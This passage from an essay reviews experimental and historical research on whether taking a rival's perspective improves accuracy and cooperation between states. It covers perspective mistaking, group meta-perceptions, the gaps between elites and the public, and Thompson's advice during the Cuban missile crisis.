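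Landau-Wells compared the guesses with the answers of people who had given their issue a danger rating of 50 or more. These people disagreed, so there was no single right answer. She treated each person's nine ratings as a point in space, reduced the nine dimensions to three that captured at least three-quarters of the variation, and drew a boundary around the points. A guess inside the boundary counted as accurate, because one of the worried people could plausibly have given it. For guesses outside, she measured the distance to the boundary. She also generated 500 sets of random answers to see how accurate random guessing would be.

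Among guessers who themselves thought the issue at least moderately dangerous, 80 per cent were accurate about immigration and 86 per cent about climate change. Among the rest, the figures were 60 and 59 per cent, no better than chance. The chance rate was this high because the boundary enclosed so much space that random answers often fell inside it. But these guessers' misses were closer to the boundary than random misses would have been, so they were not answering at random. Landau-Wells concludes that they tried but had the wrong picture of the people they were thinking about.

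Political loyalties do not explain the gap, because sharing the belief in the danger still made the odds of an accurate guess two to three times higher after she controlled for party or ideology. But the people who guessed accurately may have done little perspective-taking. They could simply have given their own reasons, which were likely to resemble those of other worried people.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes perspective-taking will relieve the security dilemma. An American official who regards missile interceptors as harmless is in the same position as the guessers who did badly. The officials who least need the exercise, those who already think the interceptors could support a first strike, are the most likely to understand the Russian general's fear.

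Some scholars, including Baker, expect that understanding another person's emotions will make it easier to see why that person feels threatened. Landau-Wells tested this by having some participants guess a person's emotions before guessing their concerns. The order made no significant difference. On immigration, participants who also saw it as a danger were equally accurate in either order. Those who did not were somewhat more accurate after considering emotions, but this could have been due to chance. With about 100 people in each version of the survey, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

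These results probably overstate how well people can judge a rival's views, because the participants were not guessing about enemies and nobody had a reason to deceive them. The scoring was also generous. It accepted any answer that a varied group might have given, whereas an analyst may need to know the views of one leader and a few advisers. On the other hand, a professional analyst has months to study a rival and knows much more about it than these participants knew about the strangers they imagined, so governments may do better than the unworried participants did. But those participants guessed wrong even without secrecy or deception to mislead them, so better intelligence may not be enough to prevent the same mistake.

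### Imagining and asking

Landau-Wells compared her participants' answers with random answers, not with those of people who had made less effort, so her study cannot show whether trying harder would have helped. Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested this in 25 experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). In a preliminary survey of 336 people, about two-thirds predicted that taking another person's perspective would improve accuracy on the planned tasks.

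In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers. They tried to recognise emotions from photographs of faces, eyes or body postures, to tell real smiles from fake ones, or to spot lies on video. The researchers told some participants to imagine being the person they were looking at and gave a control group no special instructions. Those who imagined being the other person took longer and reported trying harder to adopt that person's perspective. Overall, they were slightly less accurate than the control group, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect varied between experiments, and in one of the fake-smile tests perspective-taking improved accuracy.

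A photograph gives little information about a person, so the next nine experiments used people who knew something about each other. Romantic partners, or strangers who had just introduced themselves, predicted what the other would think of activities, films, jokes, works of art or opinions. In one experiment, MBA students played a manager and a senior partner in a performance review, then guessed what the other thought. Perspective-taking did not improve accuracy here either. It made predictions slightly worse on one measure and made no significant difference on two others.

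These failures are surprising because perspective-taking can make people rely less on their own point of view, as its advocates want. Four of the experiments included a puzzle in which a girl puts her violin in a blue container and her sister moves it to a red one while the girl is out. People who know where the violin is tend to overestimate the chance that the girl will look in the red container first. Participants told to take her perspective made this error less. But people who set aside their own view have to replace it with a guess about the other person's view, which may be no more accurate. Couples, for example, often have similar tastes, so a man who assumes that his wife shares his opinions will often be right, and imagining that hers differ may make him less accurate.

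The last experiment compared imagining with asking in 104 couples. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how far the other would agree with 20 opinion statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements. These couples only talked about the statements, so the predictor still had to work out which number the partner would choose.

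| What the predictor did first | Average error in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Predictor's estimate of number exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

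Asking improved accuracy only on the statements the couple had discussed. Imagining did not help on any measure, and it made the average error significantly larger than in the control group.

The predictors could not tell how well they had done. On average they thought they had got about 14 statements exactly right, but the true figure was about six, and those who were more confident were not noticeably more accurate. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people understand other minds, concludes that asking is the most widely effective method. It also concludes that people seem largely unable to tell when the method they are using is effective. An analyst's feeling that she understands a rival is therefore weak evidence that she does.

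The couples experiment is better evidence for the value of true information than for the value of questioning a rival. A wife has little reason to mislead a husband who asks whether she has old-fashioned tastes, but a Russian general might well mislead an American who asks about his fears. Fearon's model shows why the American might have to ignore the answer.

Imagining the other's view may also help more between rivals than between spouses. Eyal and colleagues point out that when two people are known to hold opposing views, anything that makes one of them less self-centred will improve her guesses about the other, even if she gains no real insight. Governments seem to make a self-centred mistake about their own weapons, as Sir Edward Grey did when he saw no danger to Germany in British naval superiority. Prompting a minister to consider the German view could reduce that error, but it could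 also produce a different one. Eyal and colleagues cite earlier experiments on competitive negotiations in which people who took an opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be.

None of this contradicts the finding by Galinsky and colleagues that perspective-taking produced better business deals. Eyal and colleagues suggest that perspective-taking may have made negotiators more willing to cooperate, or to use what they already knew about the other side's preferences. The buyers and sellers were also talking to each other, so a buyer who became curious about the seller's interests could ask.

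### Misjudging how hostile the other side is

A government also has to judge how its rival sees it, and people tend to get this wrong when groups compete. *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts* (Lees and Cikara, 2019) reports seven experiments and a survey, with 4,282 American participants in all. Most of the work involved Democrats and Republicans. In a typical scenario, one party wanted to make a sitting governor from the other party disclose his taxes. Some participants said how much they would dislike this if the other party did it to theirs. The rest imagined their own party doing it and estimated how much members of the other party would dislike it.

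Members of both parties overestimated the other party's dislike and opposition. Their estimates were about as pessimistic when the scenario mentioned only "Party A" and "Party B", so the error did not depend on feelings about a particular party. In a later experiment, participants also overestimated how much other members of their own party would object to the other side's actions, though by less. People may therefore overestimate how angry partisans are in general, especially their opponents.

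The error was not universal. When a party took a step that would benefit its opponents, participants estimated the opponents' reaction fairly accurately. In scenarios about conflicts between men and women, such as opening a single-sex school choir to both sexes, women overestimated men's objections, but men's estimates of women's objections were roughly accurate. The men were no less pessimistic than the women, but their estimates were closer to the truth because women really did object more.

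Lees and Cikara then tested whether correcting the error would change what people thought of the other side's motives. After 1,122 participants had estimated the other party's reaction, the researchers showed some of them the average reaction that party's members had actually reported. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 100, how much they thought the other party was deliberately obstructing the process. The correction lowered this rating by about four points, and by more among people whose estimates had been least accurate. Also telling participants how their own party had reacted produced no significant further improvement.

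Four points is a small change, and it may not have lasted. A week later, Lees and Cikara found no credible effect on a more general rating of obstruction, but about a quarter of the participants had dropped out by then, and they think the follow-up was probably too small to detect an effect. The immediate results seem to hold outside the United States. Ruggeri, Tunte and colleagues (2021), in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries and found both the overestimate and the benefit of correcting it. They too studied supporters of opposing political parties, not rival states.

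A government can easily overestimate a rival's hostility while also making the mistake in the security dilemma, which is to underestimate how threatening its own weapons look. An American official might correctly expect Russian anger about missile interceptors, or even exaggerate it, but attribute it to ambition because she cannot see what there is to fear. Persuading her that the Russians are less angry than she thinks would not correct her mistake about the reason for their anger.

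A government would also find it hard to copy the correction. Lees and Cikara knew the true average because they had surveyed the other party, although they note that some respondents may have understated their feelings. A government can poll a rival's public, but it cannot expect the rival's generals to answer a survey truthfully. If the rival is more hostile than officials believe, an accurate correction will make those officials more suspicious.

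### American and East Asian observers

American and Chinese analysts may be prone to different errors. Americans tend to explain behaviour by character, and they are also more likely than East Asians to project their own point of view onto others, according to research that Abbe reviews. East Asians seem to adopt another person's view more flexibly, and East Asian negotiators tend to benefit more than Western ones from taking a counterpart's perspective. But the findings are mixed, and some studies find the same biases in both groups.

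Even the clearer differences are a poor basis for predicting which government will understand the other better. The experiments with couples showed that projecting less does not necessarily make people more accurate. The research also describes general tendencies in large populations, which the few people who decide policy in Washington or Beijing may not share. Abbe herself doubts that the differences lead directly to a competitive advantage.

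Each side's knowledge of the other may matter more than how it thinks. Few Americans speak a Chinese language, few Chinese people speak English, and travel between the countries has fallen since the pandemic began in 2020. Abbe cites some China scholars who believe China understands the West far better than the West understands it. However, Landau-Wells mentions evidence that people read members of their own culture more accurately than they read outsiders, which would put both governments at a disadvantage.

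### Checking a picture of a rival

Because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, an analyst needs a way to find out whether she is wrong. Landau-Wells suggests borrowing from forecasting researchers, who treat accuracy as rare and study what improves it. An analyst can begin by writing down predictions, each with a date and a probability. The statement that Russia fears American interceptors is compatible with almost anything Russia might do. A better prediction would be that, if the United States proposes a limit on interceptors, there is a 70 per cent chance that Russia will agree within six months to discuss inspections.

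One such prediction proves little. But if she makes 20 separate predictions at 70 per cent and only eight come true, instead of the expected 14 or so, part of her picture of Russia is probably wrong. Writing predictions down also stops her from persuading herself afterwards that she expected whatever happened. Correct predictions can still mislead her while circumstances stay the same. An analyst who believed after 2014 that Putin would always stop short of all-out war in Ukraine could have kept making correct predictions for years.

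She should therefore look for evidence that would be unlikely if her picture were right. Suppose she thinks a rival is equally likely to be frightened or ambitious, and then sees it build more missiles. If a frightened government would do this 80 per cent of the time and an ambitious one 70 per cent (all these figures are invented), the new missiles should raise her estimate of the chance that the rival is frightened from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent. She could learn more by offering to limit missiles on both sides, with inspections. If a frightened government would accept 60 per cent of the time and an ambitious one 20 per cent, acceptance would raise her estimate from 50 to 75 per cent and refusal would lower it to 33 per cent.

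These percentages are guesses about the rival, so before the offer, the analyst should ask a colleague who sees the rival differently to estimate them separately. If the two disagree about what a frightened government would do, they will draw different conclusions from the same refusal.

An analyst can also describe the rival's position in writing and ask people from the other side whether they recognise it. Retired Russian officers who take part in unofficial dialogue could correct an American account of their fears about missile defence and say what it leaves out. Landau-Wells's survey suggests a more exact version, in which the officers would rate how much each of several concerns matters to them, such as a disarming first strike, the cost of an arms race or a loss of prestige, while American analysts separately guessed the ratings. Comparing the two would show an analyst which concerns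 she had misjudged, for example if she had overrated prestige and underrated the first strike.

Officers who are willing to talk to Americans may be more moderate than those in command. They may also want Washington to believe that Russia is frightened, whether or not it is. The analyst should consult several people who disagree with one another and compare their answers with what Russian officers write for their own colleagues. If they all agree that her description is accurate, she will know how people on the other side explain their position, but she will still have to judge whether their leaders act on it.

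## Whether seeing a rival's view makes people more cooperative

An American analyst who learns that Chinese officers fear encirclement might recommend sending fewer warships to the western Pacific, or sending more to keep China in check. Researchers have tested which response people tend to have by asking some to consider the other side's view and comparing their choices with those of people who were not asked.

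### Chinese and American respondents

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States for *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*. They found signs of the reasoning behind the security dilemma in both countries. According to Kertzer, this reasoning was especially pronounced among the Chinese respondents.

Taking the other side's perspective significantly changed which policies people preferred, often towards escalation. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek conclude that scholars of international relations have overstated how much perspective-taking calms people. They argue that it can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals.

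Suppose researchers ask two Chinese respondents to imagine how an American admiral sees a new Chinese base on a disputed reef. One already thinks the Americans are nervous about losing access to shipping lanes. Imagining the admiral's position makes that fear more vivid to her, and she becomes more willing to accept limits on the base. The other believes the United States wants to keep China weak. He imagines the admiral planning to contain China, so he wants missiles on the reef. Both did what the researchers asked, but their earlier beliefs determined what they imagined.

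This makes average results hard to interpret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the exercise lowers support for a military build-up by 6 points out of 100 among people who think the rival is frightened, and raises it by 4 among people who think it is hostile. If 60 per cent of the public think the rival is frightened, average support falls by 2 points. If 40 per cent do, the average does not change, even though support has shifted in both groups. If only 20 per cent do, it rises by 2. The same exercise could therefore reduce public support for a build-up when relations are good and increase it after a crisis, when more people think the rival is hostile.

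*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint, reports a more hopeful result. It reanalyses data from surveys and experiments in China and the United States, and finds that perspective-taking reduced the desire to escalate. Booth and Wheeler would expect empathy to work by changing how people see the security dilemma, but little of the reduction came from such a change. Nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views, and did so more strongly among people who attributed hostile motives to the other side. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, which makes it weaker evidence, but it is still a reason not to treat escalation as the usual result of perspective-taking.

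John Herz suggested explaining the security dilemma to people, which might seem safer than asking them to imagine a rival's thoughts. Bell and Quek (2025) came close to testing this in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* They surveyed people in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, and prompted them to consider one of four factors that theorists expect to ease the dilemma. The factors were the dilemma's reciprocal nature, meaning that each side's fear feeds the other's; the possibility of telling defensive weapons from offensive ones; the two countries' economic dependence on each other; and nuclear weapons, which make a major war disastrous for both.

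None of these prompts easily reduced the threat that people perceived. Bell and Quek conclude that the security dilemma is relatively intractable, at least between these two countries. The result counts against Herz, and the second wave makes it harder to attribute to one tense moment. But a survey prompt is a weak treatment compared with years of news about a rival, and people can read a statement without absorbing it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a reminder does little than that people cannot learn to see the other side's fear.

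### Agreements on climate and nuclear weapons

A respondent who wants more missiles after imagining a rival's plans might still support a treaty that protects both countries. Casler and Groves (2021), in *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, asked 4,788 Americans about hypothetical but realistic agreements of this kind. Some respondents first had to take the perspective of China's or India's leader. All respondents then said how much they personally supported the United States accepting a treaty requirement, either to reduce carbon emissions or to stop developing and producing tactical nuclear weapons.

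Considering the foreign leader's view increased support modestly. Most of the effect came from people weakly attached to a political party. In a summary for the Journal of Politics blog, Casler and Groves identify these people as Independents and moderate Republicans. The researchers had expected Democrats to move less, partly because Democrats already favoured cooperation more.

Casler and Groves's explanation is that seeing an issue through another state's eyes broadens what people consider when they form an opinion, but that party loyalty weakens this effect. An American who had thought only about petrol prices might start to wonder what China would do if the United States refused to cut its emissions. A committed partisan has more ready-made answers. When Casler and Groves sorted respondents' answers by topic, American exceptionalism and scepticism about climate change were among the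 topics for strong Republicans but not for Independents.

People's self-reported empathy correlated substantially with their support for cooperation. The experimental effect was much weaker, which suggests that the correlation partly reflects other differences between people who score high on empathy and those who score low. For example, high scorers may also be more likely to have grown up in families that approved of treaties, and teaching other people to take a foreign leader's perspective would not give them that background.

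These results are more encouraging than those from the security surveys, and the different tasks may explain why. A treaty offers something to both sides, so a respondent who considers the Chinese view can see why China would want to keep it, whereas in a military dispute she may see only why China would want to win. But Casler and Groves asked about India as well as China, and questioned only Americans. Respondents can also support a treaty in a survey without giving anything up or believing that the other side will comply. A respondent could favour a nuclear agreement because she distrusts China and wants it bound by rules.

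### How competition turns understanding into suspicion

Laboratory experiments show more exactly how perspective-taking goes wrong. In *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking*, Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman (2006) studied groups that had to share a limited resource. In one experiment, participants represented different interests in a dispute over fishing. People in such disputes usually think it fair for their own side to get a large share. Participants who considered the other members' perspectives said a smaller share would be fair for them than other participants did, but then took more.

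When the participants thought about the others, they noticed how much the others stood to gain by being greedy and expected them to act on it. They then took more themselves to avoid being the only ones holding back, a response Epley and colleagues call reactive egoism. It occurred particularly in competitive settings, where people are quick to assume that others are selfish.

Imagining the rival's position could change a government's choice in the assurance version of the AI game, where restraint is better only if the rival is more likely than not to hold back. An American official who puts that probability at 60 per cent would recommend restraint. If she then imagines herself in Beijing and considers how tempting it would be to get ahead while the Americans wait, she may lower her estimate to 40 per cent and recommend racing, even though nothing else has changed.

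This is a mistake if the new estimate is wrong. Perspective-takers in competitive negotiations tend to overestimate an opponent's selfishness, so the official may have decided against restraint that China would have returned. In a prisoner's dilemma, she would have recommended racing whatever she expected China to do. Reactive egoism therefore does the most damage where the two sides could have cooperated.

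Jason Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *From Glue to Gasoline*, found that competition can also make people who take a rival's perspective less honest. Across several experiments, perspective-takers in competitive situations were more inclined to use underhand negotiating tactics, deceive their partners and cheat on a word puzzle. Pierce and colleagues think that people in a competition imagine what a rival might do to them and try to do it first. In cooperative situations, perspective-taking instead supports helpful impulses. They therefore describe it as amplifying whatever relationship already exists.

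This account fits the treaty and security surveys fairly well, and it fits the research Abbe reviewed, in which both sides benefited only when they saw the task as collaborative. It also helps explain why perspective-taking led to more deals in the 2008 negotiation experiments, where both sides could gain. But cheating on a word puzzle is very different from secretly breaking an arms agreement, and a government has lawyers, allies and inspectors to consider. They would have to restrain the tendency that the experiments show.

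They also suggest that the order of events matters. American and Chinese officials who begin by imagining each other's war plans may become more suspicious. Wright would advise them to agree first on a problem that neither can solve alone, such as keeping a dangerous pathogen from terrorists. Each then has a reason to look for what the other needs in order to help. But rivals may have to understand each other a little before they can agree on the problem.

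### Being heard and exchanging stories

In most of these experiments, people had to imagine what the other side thought. In *The Power of Being Heard*, Emile Bruneau and Rebecca Saxe (2012) instead had members of groups in conflict communicate in pairs, matching Mexican immigrants with white Americans in Arizona, and Israelis with Palestinians. One member of each pair wrote about the difficulties of life in their society, and the other had to summarise the account accurately. Bruneau and Saxe call the first role perspective-giving and the second perspective-taking.

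White Americans and Israelis came to see the other group more positively after listening and summarising, while the attitudes of Mexican immigrants and Palestinians improved more when they described their own difficulties to someone who listened. Palestinians who wrote an essay on the same subject but did not send it to anyone did not change their attitudes, so the benefit seems to have come from being heard rather than from describing their difficulties.

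Bruneau and Saxe suggest that the difference reflects power, because members of the weaker group already know a good deal about how the stronger group sees things and are used to being ignored. If the same holds between governments, a powerful state that wants better relations with a weaker one should spend more of a meeting listening, while asking the weaker side to consider the powerful state's worries may achieve little. The implications for the United States and China are less clear, because each can regard itself as the side that nobody listens to. The participants also spoke for themselves, whereas a diplomat who describes her country's grievances is following instructions, and her listener knows this.

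*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2020) provides much stronger evidence that a conversation can have lasting effects. In three field experiments, 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven places in the United States. In the first, canvassers who only gave arguments in favour of unauthorised immigrants had no effect. Other canvassers gave the same arguments, but also exchanged personal stories with the voter and listened without judging. These conversations reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months. The other two experiments had similar results for attitudes to transgender people.

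The effects were small. In the first experiment the change was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Even so, four months is a long time for the effect of a single conversation to last. In later work, Kalla and Broockman tested different kinds of story separately and found the best support for what they call perspective-getting, in which a voter hears about the experience of someone from the other group.

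Asking people to recall a similar experience of their own seems less dependable. In *Counter-Projection in a Polarized Political Climate*, Denning (2022) studied Americans' tendency to assume that political opponents have traits and preferences opposite to their own. She asked participants to remember being in circumstances like the opponent's, with inconsistent results. A person's memory of a similar situation can be a poor guide to how someone else experienced theirs, and an American officer may have no memory that resembles being on the weaker side of a nuclear balance.

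| Experiments | What people did | Who took part | Result | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kertzer, Brutger and Quek | Took the other country's perspective | Chinese and American publics | Policy views changed, often towards escalation | Tested within the survey |
| Bell and Quek | Considered reasons for feeling less threatened | Chinese and American publics | Perceived threat did not fall easily | Tested within the survey |
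| Casler and Groves | Took a foreign leader's perspective | American public | Modestly more support for treaties, mainly among weak partisans | Tested within the survey |
| Epley and colleagues | Considered other group members' views | Laboratory participants | Fairer judgements but more selfish choices in competition | Tested in the same session |
| Bruneau and Saxe | Described difficulties or summarised them | Members of groups in conflict | Warmer attitudes, depending on role and group | Main test soon after the exchange |
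| Kalla and Broockman | Exchanged stories with a canvasser | American voters | Small fall in hostile attitudes | At least four months |

The more successful methods gave people information about someone else, or someone to listen to them, while the less successful ones mostly left people to rely on what they already believed. That agrees with the experiments on accuracy, in which asking a partner about their views improved accuracy but imagining those views did not. But the successful methods were also tested on easier cases. Unauthorised immigrants pose no military threat, so a voter who becomes more sympathetic to them does not expose his country to attack. Israelis and Palestinians are closer to hostile states, but Bruneau and Saxe measured how the participants felt about each other, not whether they would accept a military risk. None of these studies tested whether listening to a real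 member of a rival nation makes people choose restraint when restraint could leave them worse off.

### Gaining public support for restraint

A government may not need its citizens to like or even understand a rival, as long as they accept an agreement with it. Quek and several colleagues have studied, mostly in China, what makes people tolerate concessions. Quek and Samuel Chan's *Managing Nationalism* (2024) tested persuasive messages that the Chinese government uses to contain hostility towards foreigners. The messages made people more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when they did not change how people felt about it. They worked less well on highly patriotic citizens, unless those citizens could clearly see that the government was trying to persuade them.

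The reason a government gives for backing down also affects how the public responds. In a survey experiment in China in 2015, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2018) asked people to judge a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval was higher when the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, pointed to the cost of conflict for China's development or accepted mediation by the United Nations. It was lower when he backed down after American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks. An American official who knows this and wants China to make concessions has a reason not to threaten it in public.

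The other side's words can also undo a concession. During the US-China trade war, Quek and John Koo (2024), in *Win-Win Deescalation*, looked for ways a Chinese government could back down and still present the result to its public as a win. Some worked, but when the American government used the same language to claim its own win, it could damage the Chinese government's effort, even if the United States was the one backing down.

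White could fairly cite this as a case for empathy among leaders, since an American president would have to consider how his victory speech sounds in Beijing. Those who think incentives decide whether rivals cooperate could reply that the Chinese public accepted the concession because its own government gave it a reason to, without taking anyone else's perspective. Each would be partly right. The experiments suggest that a few people on each side need to understand the other's domestic politics, but that it may be unnecessary to persuade a whole population to take the rival's perspective.

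This requires much less than the grassroots change in psychology that Wright hopes for. But public approval in a survey does not guarantee that generals will obey or legislators will vote in favor, and a government can use messages to inflame its public as well as to calm it. Quek and two co-authors also found in Japan that the strategies that protect a leader's standing at home generally did not repair his reputation abroad.

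### Do leaders respond like the public?

Nearly everyone in these experiments was an ordinary citizen, a student or a volunteer. Political scientists often object that leaders are different, because they have more experience and can consult experts. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, tested this objection by collecting studies that ran the same experiment on members of the public and on elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. These studies contained 162 pairs of treatments. After he allowed for the differences expected by chance in so many comparisons, the two groups responded differently in only 19 of them, or about 12 per cent.

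Kertzer also compared the opinions of 5,741 foreign policy elites and 20,479 members of the American public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The two groups' views looked much more alike once he adjusted for characteristics such as age and education. On this evidence, much of the apparent gap between leaders and the public comes from who becomes a leader rather than from what leaders learn in office.

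That would help justify applying the surveys to governments, but Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in a replication of Kertzer's article, found a weakness in the first result. Many of the treatments seem to have had no effect on either group. Only 28 clearly changed the public's responses, and only 30 clearly changed the elites'. If a treatment has no effect on either group, the two will look alike even if they would respond differently to a treatment that worked.

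| Treatments compared | Share in which elites and public clearly differed |
|---|---|
| All 162 in Kertzer's analysis | 12% |
| 90 left after removing placebos and similar cases, and merging related treatments | 23% |
| 28 that clearly affected the public | 43% |
| 30 that clearly affected elites | 63% |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the gap. Selecting treatments because they had a clear effect on one group also selects some flukes, which are unlikely to appear in the other group. Guntermann and Lenz warn that the numbers are too small for strong conclusions, but they do confirm that elites and the public tend to make similar decisions when researchers have not tried to influence them, with a correlation of 0.87 across the control groups.

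Small samples add to the uncertainty. The elite sample had 50 people or fewer in about half of the treatments that Guntermann and Lenz retained before merging any. A standard calculation shows that an experiment that splits 50 officials into two equal groups can reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is ten times the effect of Kalla and Broockman's conversations about immigration. A study of that size could easily miss an important difference between officials and voters.

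The case that leaders resemble everyone else is stronger for the biases that make rivals look hostile. Guntermann and Lenz found that elites and the public differed in five of the 24 treatments that tested a well-known psychological bias, compared with 27 of the 66 that did not. These counts are not corrected for the number of comparisons. Leaders are probably about as prone as voters to such biases, but it remains unclear whether a perspective-taking exercise would push them in the same direction.

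### Advisers and group decisions

Leaders also have advisers, who might correct a hasty judgement. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, tested this in three large experiments. They studied reactive devaluation (valuing an offer less because a rival made it), the tendency to assume that harmful acts were deliberate, and the tendency to take greater risks to avoid a loss. Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. Groups in which a leader decided after hearing from the others did not differ significantly from groups whose members decided as equals. Diverse groups were no less biased and had slightly more trouble agreeing.

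In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer applied this to the war in Ukraine. He thought that Putin might take more military risks because the invasion was going worse than Putin had expected, and that discussion with advisers was unlikely to make him more cautious. Given the experiments, it is unsafe to assume that a bias will disappear when several people discuss a decision. Advice may still help, since real advisers have knowledge that survey respondents lack.

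Groups may also be harder to reassure than individuals. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne and colleagues (2025) found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when new information arrived. The study did not quite test reassurance, because resolve is a willingness to stand firm, which even a peaceful state may have. But if committees are as slow to revise their view of a rival's intentions, a single gesture of the kind Osgood proposed would have less effect on a national security council than on a president deciding alone.

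Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) examined 2,685 discussions of foreign policy between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Governments became more likely to choose conflict as hawkish advisers came to dominate the debate, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views. This is a correlation, and a president who already expects a fight may invite hawkish advisers. Still, it supports Baker's worry that a few people's understanding of a rival will not last unless it spreads through the government, because a president who has come to understand Russian fears will still hear most of his options from other people.

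Time to think may matter as much as company. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that intuition favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends to favour diplomacy. Their evidence comes from an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by American foreign policy elites during the Cold War and a case study of Reagan. The participants in Epley's fishing dispute also stopped to think, but they thought about how greedy the others might be. More time is therefore likely to help an official most if she spends some of it looking for reasons to doubt her first impression.

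Even if leaders responded quite differently from voters, public opinion would still limit what they could sign, and leaders can misjudge those limits. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of 13,687 Americans with what 4,852 members of the foreign policy elite believed the public thought. The elites consistently believed the public was more isolationist than it was. They also underestimated how much the public would respond to the opinion of an international organisation. An official might therefore misread voters as well as the Chinese, and reject an agreement with China because she wrongly thinks voters would never accept it.

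### A more decisive experiment

A better test would pair American and Chinese participants and have them play for money that matters to them. Researchers would privately give each player the payoffs of an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, as Yoder and Haynes did, so that some want mutual restraint and others would rather exploit the other player's restraint. Before choosing, one group of pairs would do nothing, a second would imagine the other player's position, and a third would exchange questions and answers. Half the pairs in each group could also sign an agreement that the researchers enforce.

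Such an experiment would distinguish between the three views. White would expect exchanging questions to increase cooperation between players who both want restraint, even without enforcement. McMaster and Abbe would expect players who understood their opponents to earn more, whether by cooperating with them or taking advantage of them. Those who think cooperation depends on enforceable commitments would expect the agreement to make most of the difference and the questions to add little. If the imagining group cooperated less than the group that did nothing, and the drop was mainly among people who were suspicious at the start, that would confirm Kertzer, Brutger and Quek's account of backfire.

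The researchers would have to record what each player believed about the other before and after the exercise. Since they know each player's true payoffs, they could tell whether someone became less cooperative because she correctly understood an exploitative opponent or because she misjudged a peaceful one. Surveys about real governments can't distinguish these two cases. The researchers should also check that the players took in the treatment, as Guntermann and Lenz recommend, and bring them back after several months to play against someone new.

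The study would need a large but manageable number of participants. Suppose that 40 per cent of pairs in which both players want restraint would cooperate without help, close to the best pooled rate in Yoder and Haynes's experiment. Each of the six groups would then need about 380 such pairs, or roughly 2,300 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 50 per cent. Testing whether the effect differs between trusting and suspicious players would take about four times as many. Pairs with an exploitative player would be in addition to these totals.

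The experiment would be harder to run with officials. If 100 pairs of current or former American and Chinese officials took part, perhaps with help from the organisers of unofficial dialogues, the researchers could compare only two of the conditions. They could reliably detect a rise in cooperation from 40 per cent only if it reached about 67 per cent. It would make sense to run the experiment on the public first, then give the officials whichever treatment had the largest effect. Officials playing for their own money would still not be responsible for their country's safety, so the researchers would also want to follow a few real negotiations, recording each side's predictions about the other in advance.

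## The record of rivals facing nuclear, biological and health dangers

Nobody has run such an experiment on governments making real decisions. The nearest substitute is history, which has no control group. But for a few episodes, diaries, cables and secret tape recordings show what leaders believed about a rival before they knew the outcome. Historians can use these records to study what changed those beliefs and what the government did next.

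### Thompson's advice in the Cuban missile crisis

The former ambassador in McNamara's story was Llewellyn Thompson, who had learned about Khrushchev through years of perspective-seeking. One evening in May 1961, Khrushchev invited Thompson and his wife to his box at an American ice show and then to dinner. The two men argued about Berlin and never went back to the show. When Khrushchev suggested that each side withdraw about a third of its troops from Germany, Thompson said that Americans would rather deal with the Russians than leave the Germans to keep the peace. "I refuse to believe that your Germans are any better than ours," he added. Khrushchev laughed and offered to shake on it. *The Kremlinologist*, by Thompson's daughters (Thompson and Thompson, 2018), presents the cables in which he reported such conversations. In one, he warned Kennedy not to push Khrushchev so hard that his only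 choices were war and humiliation.

Thompson gave similar advice in October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Los Angeles Times (1997) quotes him telling Kennedy on 18 October to "make it as easy as possible for him [Khrushchev] to back down". His daughters think his greatest contribution was to turn the discussion from bombing Cuba to a naval blockade, followed by a demand, backed by the threat of attack, that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Thompson used his understanding of Khrushchev both to make a threat work, as McMaster would recommend, and to give Khrushchev a way out, as White would.

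On the evening of 26 October, Khrushchev offered in a private letter to remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he publicly demanded that the United States also withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy thought he would have to make the trade. Thompson said, "I don't agree, Mr. President," because he thought Khrushchev might still accept the private terms and claim to have saved Cuba.

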